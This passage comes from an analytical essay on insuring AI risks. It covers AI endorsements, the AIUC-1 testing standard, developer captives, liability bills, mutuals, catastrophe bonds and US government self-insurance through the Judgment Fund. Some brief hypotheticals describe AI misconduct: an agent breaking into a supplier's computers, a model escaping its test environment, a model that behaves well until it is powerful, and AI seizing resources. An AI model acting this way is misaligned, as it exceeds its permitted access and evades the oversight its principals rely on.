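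CFC, a specialist insurer in London, added explicit AI cover to seven of its existing product lines in June 2026, which turns customers' silent cover into affirmative cover without a separate policy. Leung and colleagues associate CFC mainly with intellectual property claims and technology errors. AXA XL has added a similar endorsement to its cyber policies for companies that build their own generative AI. It covers corrupted training data, negligent use of unlicensed material and breaches of the EU's AI Act, but excludes intentional or grossly negligent acts. In China, PICC is piloting a policy for AI-generated content that infringes someone's copyright, portrait rights or reputation.

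Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), has the most demanding requirements. It insures AI agents and ties coverage to its own standard, AIUC-1, which has requirements for areas such as security, reliability and the handling of personal data. Auditors check a company against the standard, and testers then try every quarter to make its agents misbehave. Frequent testing makes sense because agents change quickly. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of the tasks an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, it grows eightfold between annual renewals but only about 1.7-fold between quarterly tests.

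AIUC's business depends on other insurers accepting this approach, and its report, with dozens of co-authors from insurers, universities and AI companies, recommends standards and regular testing to the whole industry. Insurers had a similar interest when they helped pay for Underwriters Laboratories, whose tests were still useful. An insurer that relies on a weak standard should eventually pay for it in claims, but until then a standard that is easy to pass attracts more customers. The quality of AIUC-1 will therefore depend partly on whether anyone other than AIUC and its customers examines the test results.

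Some of these firms also risk less than a traditional insurer would. Armilla chooses customers and sets prices on behalf of insurers that supply the money, and Testudo planned to work the same way through Lloyd's. The insurers can withdraw if claims run high, which gives the start-ups a strong reason to choose customers carefully. But the start-ups earn fees as soon as they sell a policy, and the claims may arrive years later.

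### Will the market solve the problem anyway?

Kenneth Abraham, the critic of regulation by insurance, is much more optimistic about the availability of AI cover. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict that worries about insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that silent cover already pays for many AI losses, and they expect affirmative cover to grow as cyber insurance did, from almost nothing to $16.6 billion in the United States. They also want courts to consider each kind of AI harm separately, so that a difficult problem with copyright, for example, does not make bodily injury seem uninsurable.

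The argument about categories is persuasive because insurers have long understood injuries and property damage, and a badly designed part is no harder to assess because AI designed it. The market is also behaving roughly as Abraham and Sharkey would expect. Leung and colleagues found some insurers specialising in model performance and others in copyright or deepfake fraud, while other policies excluded AI. McMullin expects some insurers to charge extra for AI instead of excluding it, because broad exclusions make a policy harder to sell.

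The reliance on silent cover is less convincing, because the exclusions remove it. How much of it disappears depends on how many insurers use the exclusion forms they have filed. The comparison with cyber insurance also has limits. Insurers usually sell a little cover, learn from the claims and then expand. Trout and colleagues argue that this will not work for AI agents, because the agents will have changed by the time the claims come in. They still think insurers could offer a single business billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if they cooperate on incident data, standards and testing. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the market will get there without help.

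Growth did not solve the problem of shared failures for cyber insurers either. Abraham and Sharkey are probably right about ordinary claims against individual businesses, but their argument gives much less reason to expect insurers to cover the failure of a widely used model.

An insurance market can be large without making anyone safer, as Schwarcz and Wolff argue of cyber insurance. Abraham's optimism about the supply of AI insurance is therefore consistent with the earlier scepticism about its effect on safety.

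### Do insured AI systems fail less often?

There appears to be no published evidence that any of these policies has reduced AI failures. Most have existed for less than two years. aiSure is older, but Munich Re examines models before agreeing to insure them, so the insured models were probably better than average to begin with, and their record would not show how much the insurance itself reduced failures.

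National figures are not enough to answer the question either. The Stanford AI Index counted 362 AI incidents in 2025, 55 per cent more than the year before, and American lawsuits over generative AI grew almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, according to Testudo. But companies also used far more AI. Trout and colleagues report that business spending on frontier AI grew by over 300 per cent in 2025, so each system may have failed less often even as incidents rose. Lawsuits are also a poor measure of failure because many concern how a developer trained its model.

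A useful study would compare failures per task for similar AI agents with and without insurance. It would also have to account for which firms buy insurance. Firms that have had severe failures want cover more, which would make insured systems look worse, while careful firms pass audits more easily, which would make insured systems look better. A requirement that took effect for different firms on different dates, like the Texas bond rule, would avoid both problems, but there is none for AI.

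For now, the best reason to expect some benefit from these policies is that insurers can test AI systems directly. They can put an agent through thousands of simulated conversations before they set a price, and again after every update, whereas they cannot stage meltdowns to see how a reactor's operators respond. Testing should work best for frequent and recognisable failures, such as a customer service agent inventing a refund. It is much less informative about rare failures that nobody thought to test for, or those that appear only when many agents interact.

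Exclusions could eventually give businesses a reason to accept this testing. Insuraviews expects some exclusions to become blanket bans on AI cover, and others to restore cover for AI use that a customer discloses and lets others audit. A business facing the second kind could decide whether the restored cover is worth the cost of an audit.

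## Could insurance discipline the companies building the most powerful AI?

A flaw in a widely used AI model can harm thousands of businesses at once, and usually only the company that built the model can fix it. An insurer that covered much of that company's liability would have good reason to press for safer models. But the companies that build the most capable models have very little insurance for their size.

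According to CSIS, OpenAI's insurance reportedly covers up to about $300 million. That is about a fifth of the $1.5 billion copyright settlement that Anthropic agreed to pay out of its own funds. Anthropic has also reportedly considered using investors' money for future settlements.

A developer that pays for its own accidents has a strong incentive to avoid them, as long as it can afford to pay. But much of a developer's value depends on the income that investors expect it to earn, and a catastrophe could destroy those expectations just as victims made their claims. A company valued at hundreds of billions of dollars could then be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it owed.

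Both companies have reportedly considered captives, which would not bring in an outside underwriter. If a developer started taking more risks, a commercial insurer would charge more, and the developer would lose that money for good. If its captive charged more, the money would stay within the group, and the developer's leaders could overrule the increase. The captive would also be unlikely to turn away its only customer. It might buy reinsurance, but the reinsurer would have a stake only in the part of the risk it accepted.

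### Who pays when a model acts on its own?

Insurers can discipline developers only if the law makes developers pay for harm, and American law on this is unsettled. The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue it would work better. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the president's AI task force warned developers to report incidents immediately and remedy the harm, but it did not specify any penalty.

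Legal experts doubt that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough. A developer trains the model, but a customer chooses its task and gives it access to other systems. Few precedents show how to divide the blame, or how careful a developer has to be. If a retailer's AI agent, told to negotiate with suppliers, broke into one supplier's computers to read its price list, the supplier could sue the retailer, the developer or both. An underwriter cannot easily price either company's policy without knowing who would lose.

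Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). In October, Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

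Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A duty of care normally works like a negligence rule, so a developer that met the standard would owe victims nothing. Trout thinks insurance works best when the law goes further, either by making developers pay without proof of fault or by directing all claims to one company, as nuclear law does.

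None of these proposals appears to require insurance. More proposals may follow after Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, because they plan to clarify when AI companies are responsible for harm, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

California has moved away from liability. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a liability-focused bill, and a year later he signed S.B. 53, which requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff note that S.B. 53 limits penalties to $1 million even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. That limit on state penalties doesn't cover damages that victims might win in court.

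Outside audits may soon give underwriters new information about AI developers. In September 2026, AI companies made voluntary safety commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including a promise to hire outside auditors. An insurer could ask to see an auditor's findings before quoting a price. How useful the findings are will depend on how thorough the auditors are and how much the developers let them see.

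### Insurers in place of hired auditors

Weil (2026) argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that auditors are likely to be lenient if developers choose and pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued securities could shop around for a favorable credit rating, and the rating agencies competed for their business. Weil sees the same conflict of interest in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026 that would require the largest developers to hire licensed private verifiers to audit their risk management. A failed California bill would have gone further by protecting developers from lawsuits if they met a private body's standards.

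Under Weil's alternative, the government would set a minimum amount of liability insurance for frontier developers and check that insurers could pay claims. Insurers would assess the danger, hiring the same specialists that a verifier would. They would base premiums on things they can observe before any accident, such as the amount of computation used to train a model, its results in safety tests and how widely the developer deploys it. Policies would last a year and cover the whole company. A major change, such as a new frontier training run or the public release of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), would trigger a fresh assessment. Developers would remain fully liable in court even if they passed the assessment.

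The main advantage of relying on insurers is that they lose money if they underestimate the danger. However, they also compete for customers, and some cyber insurers asked fewer questions to keep theirs, even though their own money was at stake. Weil's argument is strongest for harms that happen often enough for careless insurers to lose money within a few years.

Weil accepts that premiums will barely reflect extreme and very unlikely catastrophes. If an insurer with $10 billion covers a developer that might cause $1 trillion of damage, the insurer can lose only its $10 billion, so it treats the disaster much as a firm too poor to pay the damages would. Weil therefore limits compulsory cover to losses that private capital can pay. Insurers would also have to disclose their assessments of more extreme risks and be liable for false ones, and public officials would oversee the risks that premiums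 don't reflect.

### Trout's narrow mandate

Trout also wants compulsory insurance, but only for catastrophes. Trout rejects a broad mandate with low limits that lets developers use captives, which are insurers they own. Trout argues that developers already lose customers over everyday failures, and that low limits would leave insurers with little to lose in a disaster. Trout's preferred mandate would set high limits for catastrophic harm and bar pure captives, which insure only their owners. It would also encourage the few leading developers to use a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual.

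Trout expects such cover to help because other pressures on these companies are weak or encourage risk-taking. The companies are racing for market share. Safety research has high upfront costs, and rivals can benefit from the results without paying, so each company has reason to do too little. Founders also tend to be overconfident. If five companies estimate the danger of similar models, the company with the lowest estimate may release its model first, even if the average estimate is right. An insurer that covered all five could compare their estimates.

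To see why the limit matters, suppose a frontier developer, like the plant in the earlier example, has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing a $50 billion accident and could halve that chance with a precaution costing $5 million a year. The table assumes that the premium equals the insurer's average payout and fully reflects the precaution.

| Policy limit | Yearly saving on the premium |
|---|---|
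| $50m, about the highest for specialist AI cover | $25,000 |
| $300m, OpenAI's reported cover | $150,000 |
| $500m, the limit for an American reactor site | $250,000 |
| $20bn, a possible limit under a mandate | $10m |

The premium savings alone would justify the precaution only under the $20 billion policy. But after nearly 70 years of insuring nuclear plants, private insurers offer $500 million per reactor site. A $20 billion policy would be forty times as large, for a technology with a much shorter record. Trout's proposal is therefore better designed for safety than a low-limit mandate but much harder to finance.

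A single insurer would have another drawback, since no competitor could take its customers if it judged risks badly or charged too much. Making it a mutual, owned by its customers, would reduce the temptation to overcharge, but the customers would also have to supply much of its capital.

### A mutual for developers

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) propose a mutual insurer that would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool their safety research. They argue that courts are too slow and poorly equipped for this work. Most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong. Trout, Kvist and Dattani all work for AIUC, which already sells AI insurance.

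The same writers cite a much older example in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. In 1752 Benjamin Franklin founded a fire insurance mutual in Philadelphia, where wooden houses stood close together. The mutual encouraged people to build in brick, spread knowledge of fire prevention and improved firefighting equipment. Fires spread between houses, so each member benefited when a neighbor took more care. A serious accident at one AI company could likewise bring lawsuits, regulation and public hostility to the whole industry.

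NEIL, the nuclear utilities' mutual, is a closer precedent because its members also run a few very dangerous facilities. But those utilities usually had their own territories when NEIL began, so they lost little by showing one another their mistakes. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and a detailed incident report could reveal how a new model works. Independent investigators could keep some of those details from rivals. Members of an AI mutual could also agree on weak standards that suit them all, or on expensive ones that keep new companies out.

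A mutual would not add much capital either. If five equal members shared a $50 billion loss, each would owe $10 billion, and some might not be able to pay. The risk of that bill would still give each member a strong reason to inspect the others. Each member would also have more reason to be careful than a reactor owner has under the nuclear scheme, because it would pay a fifth of any loss it caused, while a reactor owner pays about a hundredth of the second layer.

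### Catastrophe bonds

Investors outside the insurance industry could also take on some of the risk. Insurers and reinsurers already sell catastrophe bonds, which pay high interest, but investors lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) propose similar bonds for AI. Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk and could gain business from such a market.

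Investors would pay for the bond upfront, whereas a mutual's members only promise to pay. A separate legal entity would hold the investors' money in safe assets, and the developer would pay the investors a yearly sum, much like a premium. If a specified AI catastrophe happened, the entity would release the money to pay for the damage. Otherwise the investors would get it back when the bond ended.

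Reti and Weil guess that investors would lose an average of 2 per cent of their money a year. Investors want extra return for a risk they cannot measure well, so the developer would pay that 2 per cent plus another four to six times that amount, or 10 to 14 per cent in total. On a $100 million bond, that is $10 million to $14 million a year.

The payment would depend partly on an independent index of each developer's safety practices. Suppose investors use a multiple of five and believe that better practices would cut the expected loss from 2 to 1 per cent. The developer's yearly payment on a $100 million bond would fall from $12 million to $6 million. The saving is six times the reduction in the expected loss, so the investors' caution strengthens the developer's incentive to improve safety, provided the index captures the improvement.

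Much therefore depends on the index, because bondholders would not inspect a developer or set new conditions during the bond's term. Reti and Weil compare the index to credit ratings, whose conflicts of interest Weil later cited as a warning. Whoever pays for the index could put similar pressure on the people who compile it.

The bond also needs a rule for deciding when a catastrophe has happened. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, could release the money quickly, but events that reliably indicate a disaster are hard to specify in advance. Investors could instead pay once AI losses across the industry passed a fixed total. That avoids arguments about which company was responsible but weakens each company's incentive to prevent losses. Reti and Weil suggest that a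 measurable event could move the money into escrow until a court confirms who is liable.

The market would start small. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the payments would support $350 million to $500 million of bonds, or at most a third of Anthropic's copyright settlement. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, with help from regulation and more investors. Even then, it would cover only a small part of the losses from a very large accident.

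An AI disaster would probably also cause AI companies' shares to fall, which makes AI catastrophe bonds less attractive to investors who already own shares. Hurricane bonds appeal to these investors because hurricanes have little effect on the stock market. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could offset the risk by betting against technology stocks. They also argue that a lack of buyers at a plausible price would suggest that the risk was higher than developers assumed. But investors might also stay away because they distrusted the index or the payout rule.

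### An AI version of the nuclear layers

Several writers want to combine these sources of money in layers, as the Price-Anderson Act does for reactors. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes compulsory private insurance for frontier developers, then an industry-run pool, then federally backed reinsurance. Unlike the nuclear pool, Stetler's would cover recurring losses short of a catastrophe, while the government would help pay for the worst losses.

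That division seems to make the industry pay for the wrong losses. Developers already have reasons to avoid recurring losses. They most need a stake in one another's behavior for the rarest and largest losses, and Stetler's backstop would shift much of that stake to the government.

Weil comes closer to the nuclear model by suggesting that every frontier developer should pay a share of any catastrophe that one of them causes. In the example with five equal developers and a $50 billion accident, each would owe $10 billion. The precaution would then save the company that took it $5 million a year, which is what it costs, and save the other four a combined $20 million a year. The companies would have a strong reason to monitor one another, if all of them could pay their shares.

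A public backstop could start above that layer. Weil would model it on the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the government shares the cost of the worst terrorist attacks, up to a total of $100 billion a year. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered backstop for AI losses that private insurers cannot absorb, and to phase it in.

The best argument for a government backstop is that it could limit the economic damage from an AI disaster. Trout and colleagues estimate that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it caused a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew. After the September 11 attacks, the collapse of terrorism insurance froze construction projects and grounded aircraft. A backstop could prevent a similar collapse after an AI disaster without making the disaster any less likely.

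### Can anyone price an AI catastrophe?

All these proposals need somebody to price the danger. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers could do this for crashes involving self-driving vehicles, which are visible and fairly frequent. They doubt insurers could do it for many other AI risks, including AI that helps someone carry out a chemical or biological attack. There are few past cases to study, and there are many AI incidents that companies do not have to report. If a hacker uses AI to find a weakness and write the malicious code, the victim and its insurer may never learn that AI was involved.

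Insurers would also need to know which precautions work. Experts agree on general ideas such as audits, transparency and testing, but not on how to make many AI systems safe. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to help customers limit their legal liability rather than make their AI safer, perhaps by hiring lawyers early and requiring token safeguards. They prefer reporting rules like California's, which would collect the missing data. Their evidence comes from cyber insurance, where insurers have many customers and hackers keep adapting. An insurer with five frontier developers as customers could examine each one much more closely, though it would see far fewer claims.

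Trout replies, as with cyber insurance, that even crude prices can restrain the scale of a dangerous activity. An AI insurer could base premiums on training compute or the number of agents a developer runs.

The reply is correct but incomplete, because a price based on scale treats careful and careless developers alike. The price also has to be high enough to affect their plans. Weil argues that developers can afford premiums because the industry raises tens of billions of dollars for compute. By the same reasoning, a premium of $10 million a year would hardly affect how much compute they buy. Crude pricing would need something like Trout's high limits to make much difference.

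Weil argues instead that insurers need only a price at which they are willing to take the risk, not the exact chance of a disaster, and that they can charge more when they are unsure. A developer could then reduce its premium by making its systems easier to examine. Weil points out that insurers covered satellite launches, cyberattacks and nuclear reactors before they had much data on losses.

Those cases show that insurers will sell cover for new risks, but the record of cyber insurance shows that their prices may not make customers safer. A surcharge for uncertainty would work better if developers had to buy cover, since otherwise they could avoid the surcharge by going uninsured.

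Governments could help produce estimates before a disaster happens. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and recommends the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Pricing specific scenarios would show how much insurers disagreed and which losses they could not absorb. It could not show how likely the scenarios were unless insurers had another basis for judging that.

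### A loss nobody survives to claim for

An insurer loses money only when somebody makes a claim that it is able to pay. If an AI disaster killed everyone, there would be no claims, so an insurer interested only in profit would charge a developer nothing extra for raising the chance of human extinction, even if it could estimate that chance perfectly. The same is largely true of a disaster that left some survivors but no working courts or banks. Catastrophe bonds have the same gap, because investors have no financial reason to avoid a disaster after which nobody can spend money.

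Smaller disasters can also cost more than anyone could pay. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion and accepts that no private pool of capital could cover an AI catastrophe on that scale. Raising the policy limit or adding members to a mutual would not raise enough money.

Weil still expects insurance to reduce these risks indirectly, because many precautions prevent both small and large disasters. These include protecting models from theft, containing them during tests and monitoring what agents do. In July 2026 a breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, exposed weakened safeguards and failed containment. Weil argues that the worst scenarios would involve the same failures.

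The argument is persuasive for security and containment, which a developer can improve after ordinary incidents. It is weaker for a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, because such a model would produce no small claims for insurers to learn from. Spending to prevent frequent losses could also divert staff and attention from preventing rare ones.

Weil's other remedy is to make developers pay for near misses. If a company's carelessness caused a small accident that could easily have become a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, to reflect the larger danger. Suppose a model's escape from its test environment causes $10 million of damage, and one such escape in 1,000 would cause $1 trillion. The average catastrophic loss per escape is $1 billion, so the court would add $1 billion to the $10 million. This would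 give the company a financial reason to prevent a catastrophe that could leave nobody to sue it.

The court would have to estimate the one-in-1,000 chance, which is as hard for judges as it is for underwriters. Developers would also have a strong reason to hide near misses, much as some employers benefit when injured workers do not file claims. The remedy would therefore need strict reporting rules, which Schwarcz and Wolff recommend for other reasons, and investigators who could find unreported incidents.

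## How does a government carry its own risk?

Insurers, mutuals and bondholders have some influence over an AI developer because it is a private company that could run out of money. A national government can tax and borrow, so it almost never runs out of money, and it usually pays for its own accidents from public funds instead of buying insurance.

### Why large governments rarely buy insurance

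People buy insurance partly because they dislike uncertainty, and will pay more than their average loss to avoid it. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued in *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions* (1970) that a government has much less reason to pay this extra amount, because it can spread a loss over all its taxpayers.

Suppose a project is equally likely to gain or lose $1 billion. If a million taxpayers share it, each has $1,000 at stake, and a cautious person might pay $10 to avoid the gamble. That makes the total cost of the uncertainty $10 million. If 100 million taxpayers share it, each has $10 at stake. For small gambles, the amount people will pay is proportional to the square of the stake, so each would now pay a tenth of a cent, or $100,000 in total. The total is roughly aσ²/(2n), where σ is the size of the gamble, a measures how cautious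 people are and n is the number of people sharing it, so it shrinks towards zero as n grows.

The result holds only if the loss is largely unrelated to taxpayers' other income. A disaster that also caused a recession would hit them when they were already poorer. The result also fails for harms that cannot be divided among people, since a radioactive cloud is no less dangerous to each person when more people live under it. Even where the result holds, spreading the loss reduces only the burden of uncertainty. A $1 billion accident still costs $1 billion and happens just as often when the whole country pays for it, so precautions are worth as much as before.

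The other reason is that premiums cover more than losses. If an insurer spends 30 per cent of its premiums on staff, brokers and profit, a government with average losses of $70 million a year would have to pay $100 million to insure them. HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money*, the British government's rulebook for spending, adds that the state owns many different assets and borrows more cheaply than any private firm. It concludes that if the government bought insurance, "public services would cost more".

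UKGI's *Annual Report on the UK Government’s Contingent Liabilities 2026* (2026) put the expected cost of the British state's uncertain obligations at £268 billion as of March 2025. Almost 70 per cent of that was for dismantling old nuclear sites and for negligence in the National Health Service.

Smaller governments have fewer taxpayers to share a loss, and many buy insurance. British local councils insure against claims such as falls on broken pavements, according to the Government Actuary's Department's *The changing face of public sector insurance* (2020). Florida law generally limits what a victim can recover from a city to $200,000, or $300,000 for all the victims of one incident. Lannon, Sweeney and colleagues (2017), in *Risk[y] Business*, describe Florida cities choosing between full insurance, no insurance, and insurance for only the largest claims.

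### The rules on buying insurance

In the United States, a federal agency may not spend its appropriations on insurance for government property or for the liability of government employees unless a statute expressly allows it. This rule appears in *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2017), a manual from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. No statute sets the rule. Government accountants developed it in decisions going back to the nineteenth century and extended it from property to liability in 1940.

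Some of those decisions rest on a narrow idea of what insurance does. In 1918 an official refused to let an endowment for preserving Abraham Lincoln's birthplace pay for fire insurance, remarking that "fire insurance does not tend to protect or preserve a building from fire". American fire insurers had been inspecting buildings for decades by then, but the official treated a policy purely as a way to move a loss from one party to another.

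GAO later allowed some insurance that came with inspections. It rejected a purchase of boiler inspection insurance in 1931 but approved a similar one in 1946. GAO recorded that the agency in the 1946 case wanted the insurer's inspectors to check boilers and other pressure vessels at warehouses that contractors ran for it. GAO now accepts insurance if it would save money or provide a service the agency could not otherwise get. When the Architect of the Capitol asked about insuring the construction of a visitor center, GAO's *Wrap-Up Insurance for the Capitol Visitor Center* (2002) listed a better safety programme among the benefits to weigh.

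Britain makes a similar exception for boilers and lifts, because their insurance usually includes regular expert inspection. HM Treasury tells departments to compare costs and benefits before buying any policy, and it counts advice on reducing losses as a possible benefit. Both countries therefore recognise that insurers can prevent accidents. But an agency has to make the case for buying insurance each time, and agencies may be less keen to ask for an outside inspection the more they would gain from it.

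### Suing the United States

For most of American history, sovereign immunity generally kept people from suing the federal government, so an injured person had to sue the responsible official personally or persuade Congress to pass a special bill. In 1946 Congress passed the Federal Tort Claims Act, which let victims sue the government for damages. At about the same time, judges began to protect officials from personal lawsuits over their decisions. William Baxter, a law professor, described both changes in *Discussion* (1978), an edited transcript of a seminar on official liability.

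If a government lorry hits a cyclist, the cyclist first files a claim with the agency that owns the lorry, which has six months to settle it. If it doesn't, the cyclist can sue the United States in federal court, where a judge decides the case without a jury. The government is liable if a private employer would be under the law of the state where the accident happened.

The Act is less generous to victims of the most dangerous activities. In a 1972 case about sonic booms from military aircraft, the Supreme Court ruled that the Act does not allow strict liability. The Act also bars punitive damages, so a court could not use Weil's remedy for near misses against a federal agency.

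The broadest exception protects discretionary decisions, in which officials weigh questions of policy. The leading case arose from a 1947 explosion in Texas City, when a ship loaded with ammonium nitrate fertilizer blew up and killed more than 500 people. The fertilizer was part of a government programme to help European farmers. Victims claimed about $200 million, alleging that the government had let workers bag it at too high a temperature, in flammable bags, with inadequate warnings. In 1953 the Supreme Court ruled for the government by four votes to three, and the dissenters complained that the king "can do only little wrongs". Congress later passed special legislation to compensate victims.

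Marshall Shapo, another participant in the 1978 seminar, argued that a company would have been liable for the same mistakes. The comparison is persuasive because the temperature of a fertilizer bag is an ordinary matter of industrial safety.

The Supreme Court narrowed the exception in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a case about a child who caught polio from a government-approved vaccine. A specific, compulsory rule leaves officials no discretion, so victims can sue when officials break one. If an agency's manual requires staff to test a valve every month and they skip a test, the agency may be liable. If the manual lets them test it as often as they think appropriate, the agency has a much better defense. An agency that wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has a reason to keep its own safety rules vague.

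Another exception covers the combat activities of the armed forces in wartime. Under a separate Supreme Court doctrine, soldiers cannot sue the government for injuries connected with their service. Contractors have less protection since *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. In 2016 an employee of Fluor, a US Army contractor, carried out a suicide bombing at an American base in Afghanistan. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, the Army blamed Fluor for failing to supervise the bomber. Winston Hencely, a soldier who suffered a fractured skull while stopping the attack, sued the company. In April 2026 the court let the case proceed by six votes to three, as Miller & Chevalier's *Supreme Court Further Exposes Military Contractors to State Tort Liability* (2026) explains. The Army had not authorised the conduct Hencely complained of.

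A government that buys no liability insurance may still pay for some through its suppliers. Contractors normally include the cost of their insurance in their bids, and GAO has no objection because the policy covers the contractor's risk, not the government's. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) expected contractors to rethink their risks and prices. An underwriter may look closely at a contractor that guards a base, but not at the army that runs it.

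### The Judgment Fund

If the cyclist wins, the money will almost certainly come from the Judgment Fund, a standing authorisation to pay the government's legal debts. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *About the Judgment Fund* explains that before 1956 Congress had to approve a separate payment for most judgments, so victims waited and interest sometimes built up. The Fund solved this by paying automatically, with no annual budget or fixed limit, but it covers a judgment only if no other public money is legally available. The Justice Department's *Judgments Against Government*, an archived manual for government lawyers, confirms that the Treasury pays nearly all judgments under the Federal Tort Claims Act.

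The agency at fault usually doesn't have to pay the money back. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists two exceptions, for contract disputes and for discrimination or retaliation against federal employees. Neither covers an accident that injures the public. Agencies do pay tort settlements of $2,500 or less themselves, which is the reverse of a deductible. A company with a $2,500 deductible pays the first $2,500 of every large claim, but an agency that settles a claim for $2 million pays nothing.

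Suppose an agency could spend $5 million a year on a precaution that would cut the damages it causes by an average of $25 million a year. An insured company whose premium fully reflected the precaution would save $25 million in premiums, for a net gain of $20 million. The agency would spend $5 million from its own budget, and the saving would go to the Judgment Fund. The agency may still take the precaution because its staff care about safety or fear a scandal, but it has a financial incentive not to.

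Between 2008 and 2025 the Fund made 113,969 payments worth about $60 billion, according to *Understanding the Judgment Fund*, a guide by the federal spending watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Traffic accidents were the most common kind of claim but accounted for only about 2 per cent of the money, while breach of contract accounted for roughly half. The group also questions four payments in 2026, worth about $1.9 billion in total, that bought back offshore wind leases from energy companies. No lawsuit had been filed, so it is unclear whether these were settlements. Congress stopped voting on each payment to speed up compensation, but it also lost a regular occasion to ask what had gone wrong.

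HM Treasury expects British public bodies to meet claims from money they already have, so a department that causes an accident normally has less to spend on other things.

The table compares an American agency with a company that buys liability insurance.

| | Insured company | US federal agency |
|---|---|---|
| Underwriter | An outsider with money at stake judges the danger in advance | Congress and auditors may investigate, but lose no money if they misjudge |
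| Premium | Can rise with the danger | None |
| Renewal | The insurer can refuse, usually every year | No insurer can refuse, though Congress can cut the agency's funds |
| Conditions | The insurer can require precautions | The agency writes many of its own safety rules |
| Limit on payment | The policy limit, then the company's assets | None for most judgments |

The last row favors victims, because those who win in court can collect in full, unlike the victims of Lac-Mégantic. But the Fund pays only after an accident, while the pressures in the other four rows all apply before one happens.

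### Do damages change what governments do?

The lack of a premium matters less if governments would not respond to one. *Making Government Pay* (2000), by the legal scholar Daryl Levinson, makes the best-known case that they would not. A company tries to make money, so a bill for damages gives it a reason to change. Officials do not keep the government's savings or pay its debts. They respond to votes, so damages affect them only if paying them has political consequences.

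Those consequences may be small. If a city with 500,000 taxpayers pays $10 million in damages, each taxpayer loses $20 and may never connect the loss with the decision that caused it. The programme responsible may have organised supporters who each gain much more than that. Compensation can also make a harmful policy easier to continue, because compensated victims have less reason to campaign against it. Levinson argues that damages may sometimes work, but that nobody can predict their effect without knowing how the politics will go.

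Lawrence Rosenthal, also a legal scholar, accepts in *A Theory of Governmental Damages Liability* (2007) that officials follow political incentives, but argues that liability gives them a reason to invest in safety even though the money isn't theirs. Public money is scarce, and politicians want to spend it on things that voters value. The $10 million could have paid for police officers, parks or a tax cut, so a mayor who can avoid such a payment with $2 million of training has a political reason to provide it.

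Rosenthal's argument is convincing for a government with a tight budget that pays its own claims. The seminar transcript contains an extreme example that Jerry Mashaw of Yale had read in a magazine clipping. The managers of a small Kansas town asked an insurer to cover their liability for violating people's constitutional rights, and the premium was more than the town's whole budget. They gave up the town's charter and took a collection to keep the street lights on. The outside insurer's price clearly changed what this government did, but closing the town did not necessarily make it safer.

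The argument is much weaker for a federal agency. Rosenthal's mechanism works only if damages displace spending that officials care about, and the Judgment Fund prevents that for the agency at fault. Congress could notice the cost and respond, but $60 billion over 18 years is a tiny share of federal spending. The disagreement between Levinson and Rosenthal therefore depends largely on whose budget pays, which a legislature can change. Telling whether accident rates would change too requires evidence from governments that have taken over a risk or handed one back.

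### War

Insurers usually exclude war from ordinary policies because one war can damage thousands of insured properties at once, and its likelihood depends on political decisions that are hard to predict from past claims. They sell war cover for ships separately so that underwriters can quickly change its price or cancel it.

They did both in 2026, after a war involving Iran began on 28 February. On 1 March Gard, a Norwegian marine insurer, received notices from its reinsurers cancelling cover for war risks in Iran and the Persian Gulf. Gard's *01/2026 Notice of cancellation for war risks* (2026) passed the cancellation on to customers the same day, with effect from 5 March. Gard belongs to a group of 12 shipowners' mutuals that pool large losses and buy reinsurance together. gCaptain (2026) explained that when the reinsurers withdrew, the mutuals had to withdraw too or carry the risk alone.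 Gard's notice did not affect the extra war cover of its mutual members, so customers who bought policies at a fixed price lost more.

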